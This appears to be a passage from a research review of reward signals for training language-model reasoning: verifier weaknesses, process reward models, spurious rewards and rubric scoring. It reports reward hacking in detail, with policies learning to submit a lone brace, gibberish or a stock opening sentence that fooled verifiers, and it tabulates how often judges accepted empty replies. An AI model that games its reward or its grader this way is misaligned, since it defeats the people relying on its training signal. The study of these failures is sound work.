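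*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse result for one of these checkers, which judged 67% of answers correctly on the VerifyBench benchmark, compared with 94% for GPT-4o. VerifyBench also includes multiple-choice questions and answers in words, which a tool for comparing mathematical expressions handles less well.

### Empty answers that verifiers accept

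A verifier can recognize that 180 minutes is 3 hours, so it is an obvious remedy for these rejections. Huang and colleagues ran the checker first and passed only the rejected answers to a verifier. Recall rose by about 3 points, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still correct.

However, verifiers sometimes accept answers that have no content. Zhao and colleagues gave verifiers a question, the correct reference answer, and one of ten such replies, for example a lone symbol or a stock opening phrase. A verifier should always reject these replies. The table compares how often some of the verifiers accepted them with how well the same verifiers agreed with human graders on ordinary answers. Agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

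| Verifier | Agreement with humans | Empty replies accepted, average | Highest rate for one reply on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as often as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted two-thirds of the empty replies. An ordinary test set contains few such replies, so the weakness barely affects scores on one. Acceptance rates also vary a lot by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of empty replies on a set of general questions, 28.2% on competition mathematics, and 12.4% on average overall. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

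Two common ways of improving a language model's judgment did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues asked verifiers to reason before deciding and took the majority verdict of five attempts. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt worked much better in mathematics. On GSM8K, the larger model's rate fell from 87.6% to zero. A verifier that sees the question may judge whether the reference answer solves it instead of comparing the reply with the reference. Removal helped less on a set of general reasoning questions, where the rate fell from 62.3% to 50.1% and graders often need the question.

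Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their own verifier, Master-RM-7B, on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong. None of the ten test replies appeared in the training data, so the model had learned something more general than a list of phrases to reject.

Huang and colleagues found similar weaknesses with different questions and prompts, but the rates they measured for the same models were often far lower. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4% of their replies made up of empty symbols. The prompts may explain much of this gap, since Zhao and colleagues changed the rates substantially just by removing the question. The most resistant verifiers in Huang and colleagues' tests were two xVerify models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, which give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Neither accepted more than 1.1% of any main kind of deceptive reply.

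Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading reply has more opportunity to influence the verdict when the model writes out its reasoning first. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-72B accepted two-thirds of Zhao and colleagues' empty replies without reasoning first. Huang and colleagues also mention training specifically to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is probably at least as important.

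### What fixed answers cannot show about training

All these tests use answers that exist before training starts. During training, the policy shifts toward whatever answers score well. Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword solutions without optimizing for the score, but the policies they later trained against PRMs learned wording that raised it.

Rare errors also matter much more in training. The DeepSeek-R1 run described earlier sampled about 5.3 million answers. A kind of answer that the initial policy produces once in 10,000 attempts would come up about 530 times even if its frequency never changed. If its reward was too high, each occurrence could make the next more likely. A test on a few thousand answers would probably miss the problem.

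Benchmark scores predict some uses of a reward model better than others. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between 113 reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and their results in best-of-N selection. This method chooses among answers from an unchanged policy, so the answers stay similar to those in the benchmark. They also trained policies with 17 reward models using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The benchmark identified the weakest reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained policies about equally well. Some high-scoring reward models did not help when they came from a different base model than the policy. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), reports that, among top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlate negatively with results after training.

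Huang and colleagues found that a verifier can do better on fixed answers but worse in training. Fine-tuning a small verifier raised its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on the answers that the checker had rejected, and raised its precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, from 0.68 to 0.73. When they trained a policy with it, the reward eventually rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers got worse. The policy's best average accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for a policy trained with the original verifier.

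Tests with empty replies better predicted which verifiers would be exploited in training, but not perfectly. The larger xVerify model had rejected nearly all the deceptive replies, and its rewards stayed very close to GPT-4o's during training. The original small verifier had accepted 23.6% of the replies made of empty symbols, but the policy never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their 7-billion-parameter policy was not strong enough to find the weakness. If so, a stronger one still might.

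## What policies learn when trained on surface-sensitive rewards

Researchers can see what a policy learns from a reward by tracking both the reward and the true accuracy during training. If the reward measures reasoning, both should rise.

### Training with only a process reward model

Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME. The only reward was a PRM's score, and nothing checked the final answer. One run used the Skywork PRM with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other used the Qwen PRM with 7 billion.

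With the Skywork model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems in a year's two AIME exams. The Skywork score estimates a solution's chance of success, so an accurate PRM would have given this policy an average of about 0.04. Tiwari and colleagues describe the answers the policy learned to write as elaborate but flawed.

With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

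The scoring rule makes this a good strategy. The reward is the lowest step score, so adding a step can never raise it. If a policy writes each step without a detectable error 95% of the time, a 20-step solution has only a 36% chance of avoiding a low score, while an opening sentence with no mathematics contains nothing to mark down. Once every answer in a group scored 1.0, all the advantages were zero, so the reward provided no training signal to move the policy back to solving problems.

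The Qwen model had seemed the more robust of the two in the token search. Adding 100 tokens raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but the Qwen model's best score was 0.44, below its starting score of 0.66. That search could only add text to an existing solution, though, while the policy could leave the solution out.

These runs don't show how well a better reward would have worked. The policy could solve almost none of the problems, so even a perfect answer checker would have found few correct answers to reward. At a success rate of 3%, about 61% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct one. Tiwari and colleagues report no matching run with a checker, so the policy's weakness may explain some of the flat accuracy, though not why the PRMs gave such high scores to wrong answers.

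### How much of the reward came from wording

Tiwari and colleagues then tried to measure how much of the Skywork reward came from style. They took the trained policy's answers to the 2025 AIME, which it had not seen in training, reworded them without changing the mathematics, and scored them again. If better reasoning had raised the reward, rewording should not have lowered it.

| Answers to the 2025 AIME | Mean reward |
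|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the removed part to style and the remaining 0.226 to content.

The comparison lacks a control because it includes no scores for reworded answers from the policy before training. The 43% figure holds only if rewording would have left their score at 0.246. If rewording had lowered it to 0.20, the gain between the two reworded sets would be 0.272, and the share due to style would fall to 31%. If GPT-4o's fluent prose had raised it to 0.35, the gain would be 0.122, and the share due to style would be 69%.

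The static tests suggest that the missing control would not have changed much, since rephrasing lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. But those tests used a different PRM and ordinary solutions. The trained policy's answers had drifted toward text that the smaller PRM overrates, and rewording may have made them less like its training data. GPT-4o may also have changed the content of arguments that made little sense to begin with, which would explain part of the drop.

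Using only 30 problems adds uncertainty. If average scores varied between problems with a standard deviation of 0.3, their mean would have a standard error of about 0.055, a third of the estimated style effect. Comparing each answer with its own rewording would reduce this error, but the estimate is still too rough to distinguish 43% from, say, 35%.

"Content" is also a misleading name for the 57% of the gain that survived rewording. Accuracy on the training problems had barely moved, so there is little reason to attribute that share to better reasoning. Rewording preserves the number of steps, the amount of notation and the presence of a confident conclusion, and a PRM could overrate any of these. The other 43% is best read as a rough estimate of how much of the gain depended on exact phrasing, and the share that came from something other than better reasoning was probably much larger.

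### Verifiers that policies learned to fool

A weak policy is less likely to explain the results of the verifier experiments by Huang and colleagues. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B, started with an average accuracy of 41.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training with only an answer checker raised this to 55.0% at best. When the original small verifier also reviewed the answers the checker rejected, the best accuracy rose to 57.3%. A verifier can therefore improve training by accepting correct answers that a checker rejects because of their unexpected form.

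With the fine-tuned verifier, the reward closely matched GPT-4o's assessment for about 450 training iterations, then diverged from it. For this comparison, GPT-4o regraded answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. Training eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long gibberish, which the verifier accepted even though the checker rejected it.

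The exploit probably spread fastest on problems that the policy couldn't solve. If seven of eight answers are real attempts that fail and earn 0, and the eighth is a brace that earns 1, the brace gets the highest possible advantage. On an easy problem where all eight answers earn 1, a brace gets no advantage.

This run's accuracy of 55.6% comes from its best checkpoint, so it does not reflect the later collapse. The fine-tuned verifier also failed on a second mathematics dataset, where accuracy fell from 58.7% to 55.5%. Huang and colleagues found reward hacking in general science too. A trial that stopped after 400 iterations would have missed the problem on the first dataset. The training reward alone would also have been a poor warning, because a surge in reward looks the same whether the policy has learned to solve problems or to fool the verifier.

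### Why DeepSeek-R1-Zero used rules

DeepSeek-AI avoided this risk by using rules to score the reasoning of R1-Zero, the January 2025 model described earlier. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for leaving out learned reward models. The company had observed reward hacking, and retraining the reward models would have taken substantial computing power and complicated the process. These reasons are connected, because a developer would have to keep retraining the reward model to fix new faults that the policy found.

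The company also reports reward hacking with its helpfulness reward model. As training continued, the reward rose while the policy's performance on the programming contest site Codeforces declined. Although the reward model was trained on questions that did not involve reasoning and scored only the final summary of each answer, optimizing for it seems to have damaged programming ability. The evidence is a single plot with no comparison run, so it does not show how much of the decline the reward model caused.

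DeepSeek-AI did let a language model judge some reasoning. When the company collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for a later training stage, DeepSeek-V3 compared some of the answers with references, and the policy then learned to imitate the answers that passed. Any mistakes by the judge would have entered the data, but the policy had less opportunity to find and repeat them because the judge wasn't rewarding it after every attempt.

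### Improvement from random and incorrect rewards

Flat or falling accuracy was a sign of bad rewards in these runs. Rising accuracy is weaker evidence that a reward is good. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) showed this by training models with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. Every answer earned either 1 or 0, and only the rule for assigning the reward changed between runs.

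| Reward | An answer earned 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | It matched the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matched the most common of 64 answers from the model before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | It matched a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It contained a box with something in it | 13.8 |

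Random rewards thus produced almost three-quarters of the improvement that came from rewarding correct answers. The format reward, which scores only a surface feature, also raised accuracy substantially.

The result depended heavily on the model. Random and incorrect rewards almost never improved Llama and OLMo models, and some of those models got worse. The result also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, random and incorrect rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the model's training data had been collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

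### How an empty reward can raise accuracy

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the model writing code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, though it could not run the code and had to predict the output. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with about 28% for answers in prose alone. Training with the weak and spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing code to around 90% or higher.

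A model can become more accurate this way without getting better at either method. If s is the share of answers that use code, then

accuracy = s × 60.9% + (1 − s) × 28%

With s at 0.65 this gives 49.4%, and with s at 0.95 it gives 59.3%. Using code more often would therefore add about ten percentage points, nearly half of the improvement from random rewards, assuming that code works equally well on the additional problems. In their own breakdown, Shao and colleagues attribute a similar share of the improvement, 58.3% averaged over the different rewards, to problems on which the model switched from prose to code.

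They also made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. Rewarding any answer that contained the string "python" brought the use of code above 99% within 20 steps, and accuracy rose by at least as much as it had with the prompt. Rewarding this one word improved mathematics scores because, in this model, the word was associated with a better method, writing code.

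OLMo2-7B-SFT, by contrast, was less accurate when it used code. It used code in 98% of its answers, but it was correct 21% of the time with code and 40% without. Rewarding it for format or for incorrect answers made it worse. When Shao and colleagues withheld those rewards from any answer containing "python", the model improved by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively.

Code use does not explain all of the gains. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the ban on "python" eliminated the benefit of the format reward, but the reward for incorrect answers still worked just as well on MATH-500, though it helped less on harder benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the incorrect answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still reinforced mostly sound work. They also mention that training reduced repetition.

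The effect of random rewards is harder to explain, because their expected advantage is zero for every answer. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far each token's probability can move while the algorithm reuses a batch of answers. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.05 can rise to 0.06 or fall to 0.04 before the limit applies. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 0.72 restrains it. Random pushes up and down therefore don't cancel out exactly, and common choices, which in this model included writing code, tend to become more common.

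When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, and individual runs improved or got worse by chance. They presented clipping bias as a hypothesis in the first version of the paper and made it the main explanation in their February 2026 revision. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a compatible account, in which clipped training under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's outputs are.

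A competing explanation is that the model had memorized parts of the benchmarks. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random and incorrect rewards activate shortcuts to memorized answers. It treats questions as leaked in its tests of the model's internals if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. This definition is loose because it would also include questions that the model newly solved by writing code. Tests on new problems provide stronger evidence. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on freshly generated problems, while random and incorrect rewards gave little or unstable improvement. The weak results on the 2025 AIME also support the memorization explanation. Memorization and a preference for code could both have contributed to the gains on the older benchmarks.

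### Controls for testing a reward

In the main experiment by Shao and colleagues, rewards assigned by coin toss raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, so a similar gain from a new reward would not show that the reward itself is useful. They therefore recommend comparing any proposed reward with random and format rewards, and testing it on models from several families. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, but their 7.7-point advantage over random rewards is a much better guide to the value of checking answers. Even this difference is approximate, because both runs may have been approaching the same ceiling.

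The measured gain from training also depends on how the starting score was obtained. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to prompts that meaningless placeholder text could raise its accuracy considerably before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official or standardized results. They argue that training should at least beat what good prompting achieves without it. If adding a single sentence at the start of an answer raises the score by 15 points, a reward that produces the same gain may not have taught the model anything new.

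Some improvements may also come from how a benchmark extracts answers. A program that looks for a boxed result can miss a correct answer written without a box, so a policy could raise its score just by learning to box its answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of the improvement outside the training subject is due to answer format. Grading the same answers with a more flexible method would help separate this effect from better reasoning.

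Testing a policy on problems written after its original training data helps rule out memorized answers, but it does not show which method the policy has learned. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained models to schedule activities and to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, two puzzles whose solutions a program can check completely. Performance improved under several reward designs, but often because training had reinforced superficial heuristics instead of new strategies.

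The runs with PRMs and verifiers add two more requirements for learned rewards: an independent grader should score samples throughout training, as GPT-4o did for Huang and colleagues, and training should continue long enough for the policy to find weaknesses in the reward. A run with an answer checker on the same problems would also show whether the policy could improve. Without that run, flat accuracy could mean either that the reward was bad or that the problems were too hard.

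## How taxonomy and rubric rewards are built and scored

To build a structured reward, developers choose the criteria, decide how to check each one, and pick a rule for combining the results into the single number that GRPO needs.

### Where the criteria come from

Experts can write the criteria. For *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, experts wrote 4,014 pass-or-fail criteria, an average of 19.8 per task. Annotators weighted each one by its importance to the user's request. About 40% of the criteria name a specific number, event or document, so the verifier can check for something concrete. For another benchmark, *RubricBench* (2026), annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no items per instruction, each with exactly one constraint. They wrote the items without seeing any answers, so they could not fit the criteria to an answer they liked.

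Expert time is expensive, so developers often have a language model write the criteria from a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues did this for about 40,000 questions, using GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science. The models labeled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. *MetaRubric* (2026) gives the writing model stricter instructions to identify the source facts behind each criterion, avoid giving credit twice for the same thing, and preserve quantities and negations.

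A reference answer may support only a small part of the rubric. One science question from Gunjal and colleagues is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene. Its reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol. The rubric has seven items, and only the first, worth 5 of the 25 points of absolute weight, follows from that sentence. The model that wrote the rubric supplied the rest from the question and its own knowledge. It also copied an apparent misspelling of "emulsifiers" from the question into an item worth 4 points.

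Criteria can also come from ranked answers. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model reads seven answers to a prompt, ordered from best to worst, and writes three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5. These criteria stay fixed during training. Ranked answers can reveal differences that a reference answer would not, but if the higher-ranked answers tend to be longer or better formatted, the criteria could include those surface features.

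Developers can also derive categories from errors that models have made. The six kinds of flaw that Mang and colleagues found in solutions with correct answers, such as neglected preconditions and miracle steps, could serve as a taxonomy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* automates a similar procedure for verifier errors. GPT-5.4 explained the structural reason for each error in one sentence, and the researchers clustered these sentences into three categories, each with two subcategories. A taxonomy built from past errors may miss new kinds of error that a policy learns during training.

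### Fixed categories and prompt-specific criteria

*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, uses one taxonomy for all its prompts. The taxonomy has seven broad dimensions, divided into 46 criteria and 101 scoring items. A rubric can instead include details that matter for only one question, such as the recommended dose of 150 milliequivalents in the bicarbonate example.

The main advantage of a taxonomy is consistency. Developers can test a verifier on thousands of examples of one category, correct the verifier's instructions once, and compare how often an error occurs across prompts or during training. With 40,000 separate rubrics, nobody can test each criterion this thoroughly.

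A rubric is more precise, which can make answers much easier to verify. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a fixed list of generic criteria, including "response contains correct information", and it performed worse than prompt-specific rubrics. Applying the correct-information criterion to the bicarbonate question requires knowing the right dose, while checking whether an answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents only requires reading the answer. Fixed categories can also be specific. For example, "divides by a quantity that could be zero" describes one particular mistake but applies to many problems.

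A verifier that misapplies a taxonomy category can repeat the error on every prompt, giving the policy many chances to learn to exploit it. A mistake in one prompt's rubric affects only that prompt, but if the same language model writes all the rubrics, its biases may recur across them.

Many systems combine taxonomies and rubrics. The rubric items in *RubricBench* are specific to each instruction, but annotators assign them to five shared areas: reasoning, content, expression, alignment and safety.

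### Checking each criterion

A program can check precisely defined criteria. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes using code to check requirements such as length limits and a language model to check those that need interpretation. It also describes a check for answers in which the model falsely claims to have followed an instruction.

Most criteria for reasoning need a verifier, and checking them one at a time adds many judgments. The data from Gunjal and colleagues average 7.5 criteria per prompt, so scoring 16 answers to a prompt takes 120 judgments, compared with 16 if each answer gets a single grade.

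Negative criteria can easily cause sign errors. One item in the boric acid rubric, with a weight of −1, states that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about ionic compounds. If a verifier marks this item as met because the answer avoids the mistake, a literal calculation deducts a point for good work. In training, Gunjal and colleagues avoided the problem by phrasing pitfalls positively and giving them a positive weight. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) instead has the verifier judge only how well a report matches the description, without considering whether a match is good or bad.

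### From verdicts to a score

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula that handles both signs:

R = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) / total absolute weight

The result always lies between 0 and 1. Take the problem "A number's distance from 3 is twice the number. What is it?" The equation is |x − 3| = 2x. If x is at least 3, it becomes x − 3 = 2x, which gives −3 and contradicts the assumption. If x is less than 3, it becomes 3 − x = 2x, so the number is 1. A rubric for this problem might have four items:

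| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | 3 |
| Justifies the case split | 3 |
| Gives the right answer | 2 |
| Asserts the answer without deriving it | −2 |

The total absolute weight is 10. A full derivation earns 3 + 3 + 2 for the positive items and 2 for avoiding the negative one, so it scores 1.0. "The number is clearly 1" earns only the 2 points for the right answer and scores 0.2. An outcome reward gives both answers 1. In a group with two answers of each kind, the outcome reward would give every answer an advantage of zero, while the rubric would give the derivations +1 and the assertions −1.

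Suppose an answer reads, "We translate the distance into an equation, carefully consider each case, and conclude that the number is 1." It mentions the first two steps without doing either. A strict verifier gives it 0.2, but a lenient one that credits both steps gives it 0.8. A real derivation that omits only the justification for the case split scores 0.7, so the lenient verifier would rank the summary above it. If the other three answers in a group of four were bare assertions, the summary's advantage would be +1.73, the maximum for that group size. Verifiers do make this kind of mistake. In a test on science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, about 20% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts gave credit that a panel of stronger models did not.

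Other versions of the formula treat negative criteria differently. A common one, described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), subtracts the weights of any negative criteria that apply, divides by the total positive weight, and replaces results below 0 with 0. The bare assertion then scores 0 instead of 0.2. Without the cutoff at 0, the two formulas would produce identical advantages in GRPO, because their scores differ only by a scale factor and a constant, and GRPO's normalization removes both. The cutoff makes a difference when an answer's total is negative. For example, this version gives 0 to both an unsupported wrong answer and a blank page, whereas the first formula gives the wrong answer 0 and the blank page 0.2.

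### Nominal and effective weights

Gunjal and colleagues set the weight for each label by hand, using 1.0 for Essential, 0.9 for Pitfall, 0.7 for Important and 0.3 for Optional. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists three alternatives: learning the weights from preference data, deriving them from correlations among the criteria, or adapting them during training.

The stated weights don't fully determine how much each criterion matters. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* points out that a verifier may separate good and bad answers by different amounts on different criteria. If it gives 0.9 when one criterion is met and 0.1 when it isn't, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another, the first criterion has four times the effect at equal weight. Verifiers that give only yes-or-no verdicts avoid this problem.

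Even with yes-or-no verdicts, a criterion affects training only if some answers in the group meet it and others do not. If the policy meets a criterion of weight w with probability p, independently of the others, the criterion adds w²p(1 − p) to the variance of the total before division. If a policy sets up the equation 95% of the time and gets the right answer half the time, these two items contribute 0.43 and 1.0, although the first has the larger weight. This is often useful, because training concentrates on criteria the policy does not yet meet reliably. But an easy surface requirement can also dominate early in training if only some answers meet it.

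### One grade from a verifier that has read the rubric

A developer can show the verifier the whole rubric and ask for one grade instead of adding up separate verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. Their verifier received the criteria with importance labels and rated the answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1.

This approach needs no numerical weights, and the verifier can account for how the criteria depend on each other. For example, it could give no credit for justifying a case split if the equation is wrong, whereas a weighted sum would still award the 3 points. The disadvantage is that nobody can calculate the grade from the criteria. The polished summary might raise the verifier's grade to 8 out of 10, and a developer would not know which criterion it had misjudged.

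*Kimi K2* describes a looser version, in which the model ranks its own answers by comparing them in pairs against several sets of criteria. Moonshot can mark some criteria as mandatory, but the model may still weigh them against its existing preferences.

### Gating and grouping

With a weighted sum, points from other criteria can offset a serious failure. Gating prevents this by making credit conditional. In the simplest version, the score is the weighted total if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

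*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a related method for medical questions. It divides the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol, and a group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit for an error such as delaying urgent care. Points add up across groups, so an answer can still compensate for failing one group by passing another.

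In the worked rubric, one group could contain the equation, the case split and the requirement not to assert the answer without deriving it, and have a combined weight of 8. The right answer would keep its weight of 2. The table compares the four rewards, assuming the verifier checks each criterion separately and always detects an underived answer.

| Answer | Outcome reward | Weighted sum | Gated on right answer | Grouped |
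|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full derivation | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Derivation without justified case split | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Bare assertion of the right answer | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Polished summary, lenient verifier | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sound method, arithmetic slip, wrong answer | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Blank page | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Gating on the right answer does not lower the polished summary's score, because its answer is correct. It also gives a sound method with one error the same score as a blank page, so a policy that never reaches the right answer to a problem learns nothing from that problem. Grouping does lower the summary's score, but it gives an almost complete derivation the same score as a bare assertion.

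Grouping also changes how much an improvement raises the reward. Under the weighted sum, raising the chance of setting up the equation by ten percentage points always adds 0.03 to the expected score. Under grouping, the gain depends on the other two criteria in the group. The same improvement adds 0.02 if the policy meets each of them independently half the time, and 0.065 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. A policy therefore gains little from meeting easy criteria in isolation, but it also gets a weak signal when it is far from a complete derivation.

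In practice, ProRubric's verifier reads a description of the whole group and returns a single verdict. This requires fewer judgments, but each one is broader, so the verdict may depend more on a general impression of the answer.

### Which developers report using rubric rewards

Several developers of large models report using rubrics, mainly for requests that no program can check. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used answer checkers and software tests for mathematics, logic and programming, and rubric-based comparisons for tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions. The fixed criteria mostly concern an answer's manner. Three core criteria cover clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and an objective tone. Two further rules, added to prevent reward hacking, forbid opening with praise or explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's staff wrote other criteria for particular kinds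 of instruction. A rubric can itself introduce a surface preference, since Moonshot acknowledges that its criteria may favor confident answers even when the question is ambiguous, partly because they discourage hedging.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports a similar division. For general tasks, training used a generative reward model, which writes out its assessment, with separate rubrics for each prompt. For reasoning and agent tasks, it used rule-based outcome rewards, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. An experimental version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, also adopted the data and reward method of DeepSeekMath-V2 for mathematical proofs, where checking the final answer is not enough.

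Among 2026 models, Shan and Shao report that DeepSeek-V4 used rubric-guided training data and a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. GLM-5 had criteria for chat and role-playing, including creativity and consistency over long dialogues. Shan and Shao also list Qwen3 among the systems with rubric-like criteria, but caution that developers often only partially document these practices. This is not strong evidence that rubrics improve reasoning, because Moonshot and DeepSeek-AI mostly kept outcome rewards for tasks with checkable answers.

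### Why narrow questions might help

The case for structured rewards depends on the claim that asking narrow questions reduces the influence of surface impressions, compared with asking for one overall grade. In the earlier notation, the surface term S should vary less relative to quality, Q.

Averaging verdicts across criteria reduces the effect of surface features by an amount that depends on how correlated the verifier's errors are. Suppose surface features shift each of m equally weighted verdicts by an amount with standard deviation σ, and any two shifts have correlation ρ. The shift in the average verdict then has standard deviation σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m). With eight criteria and uncorrelated errors, this standard deviation is about 0.35σ. If polished writing makes the verifier more lenient on every criterion, so that ρ is 0.5, it is 0.75σ, and adding more criteria cannot reduce it below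 about 0.71σ.

Existing tests of verifiers don't isolate the effect of asking narrow questions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that paraphrasing answers to 300 clinical cases changed three kinds of rubric score by only about one point on average, but it doesn't report how much paraphrasing changes a grade given without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics brought verifiers of all sizes closer to human preferences, and helped small ones most. But their verifiers gave a single overall grade both with and without the rubric, so the improvement came from knowing the criteria rather than from answering separate questions. The rubrics also contained information from reference answers. A fair test would give two verifiers the same criteria and reference answer, and have only one of them judge each criterion separately.

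## Training runs that compare structured rewards with other rewards

Researchers can test a structured reward by training the same policy twice on the same problems, once with that reward and once with a simpler one. Mang and colleagues came closest to testing whether the structured reward improves reasoning, because they examined the solutions as well as the final answers.

### Sound solutions in mathematics

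Mang and colleagues turned their six kinds of flaw, such as neglected preconditions and miracle steps, into instructions for writing rubrics. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro used these instructions to write a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The criteria had to name observable steps, accept any valid method and target the known flaws.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to predict the score from 0 to 10 that Gemini would give a solution under its rubric. During policy training, this reward model took the problem, the rubric and the policy's solution as input, wrote an analysis, and gave one score. They trained the policy, which also started from Qwen3-4B-Base, with PPO for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems, once with the rubric score and once with an outcome reward of 1 or 0, with the other settings unchanged.

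They compared the policies on two measures. Standard Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. Verified Pass@N counts a correct answer only if Gemini also judges its reasoning to be sound. The table gives the results on the 2024 AIME with 1,024 samples per problem. The standard scores are the verified scores plus the reported gaps between the two.

| Reward in training | Standard Pass@1024 | Verified Pass@1024 |
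|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric | 83.9% | 62.6% |

The rubric-trained policy also did better on the other three benchmarks at every N. An 8-billion-parameter policy followed the same trend.

Pass@1024 measures whether a policy finds at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts, not how often it does. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 35.9-point improvement is about 11 problems. With so many samples, the measure is also sensitive to Gemini's mistakes. If a policy produces 50 correct but unsound solutions to a problem and Gemini has a 3% chance of wrongly approving each one, the problem has a 78% chance of counting as verified.

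The rubric reward also raised the standard score, even though the outcome reward targets correct answers directly. One likely reason is that the outcome reward gives no signal on problems where every attempt fails, while a rubric can still rank the failed attempts. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning on harder problems rather than from penalties for unsound steps.

### What people found in the solutions

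Human annotators also judged the correct answers from both policies, with four attempts per question. Mang and colleagues used these labels to test Gemini's reliability, but adding them up for each policy gives a direct comparison of the two rewards.

| Reward in training | Correct answers | Sound | Unsound | Unsound share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 403 | 251 | 152 | 37.7% |
| Rubric | 457 | 304 | 153 | 33.5% |

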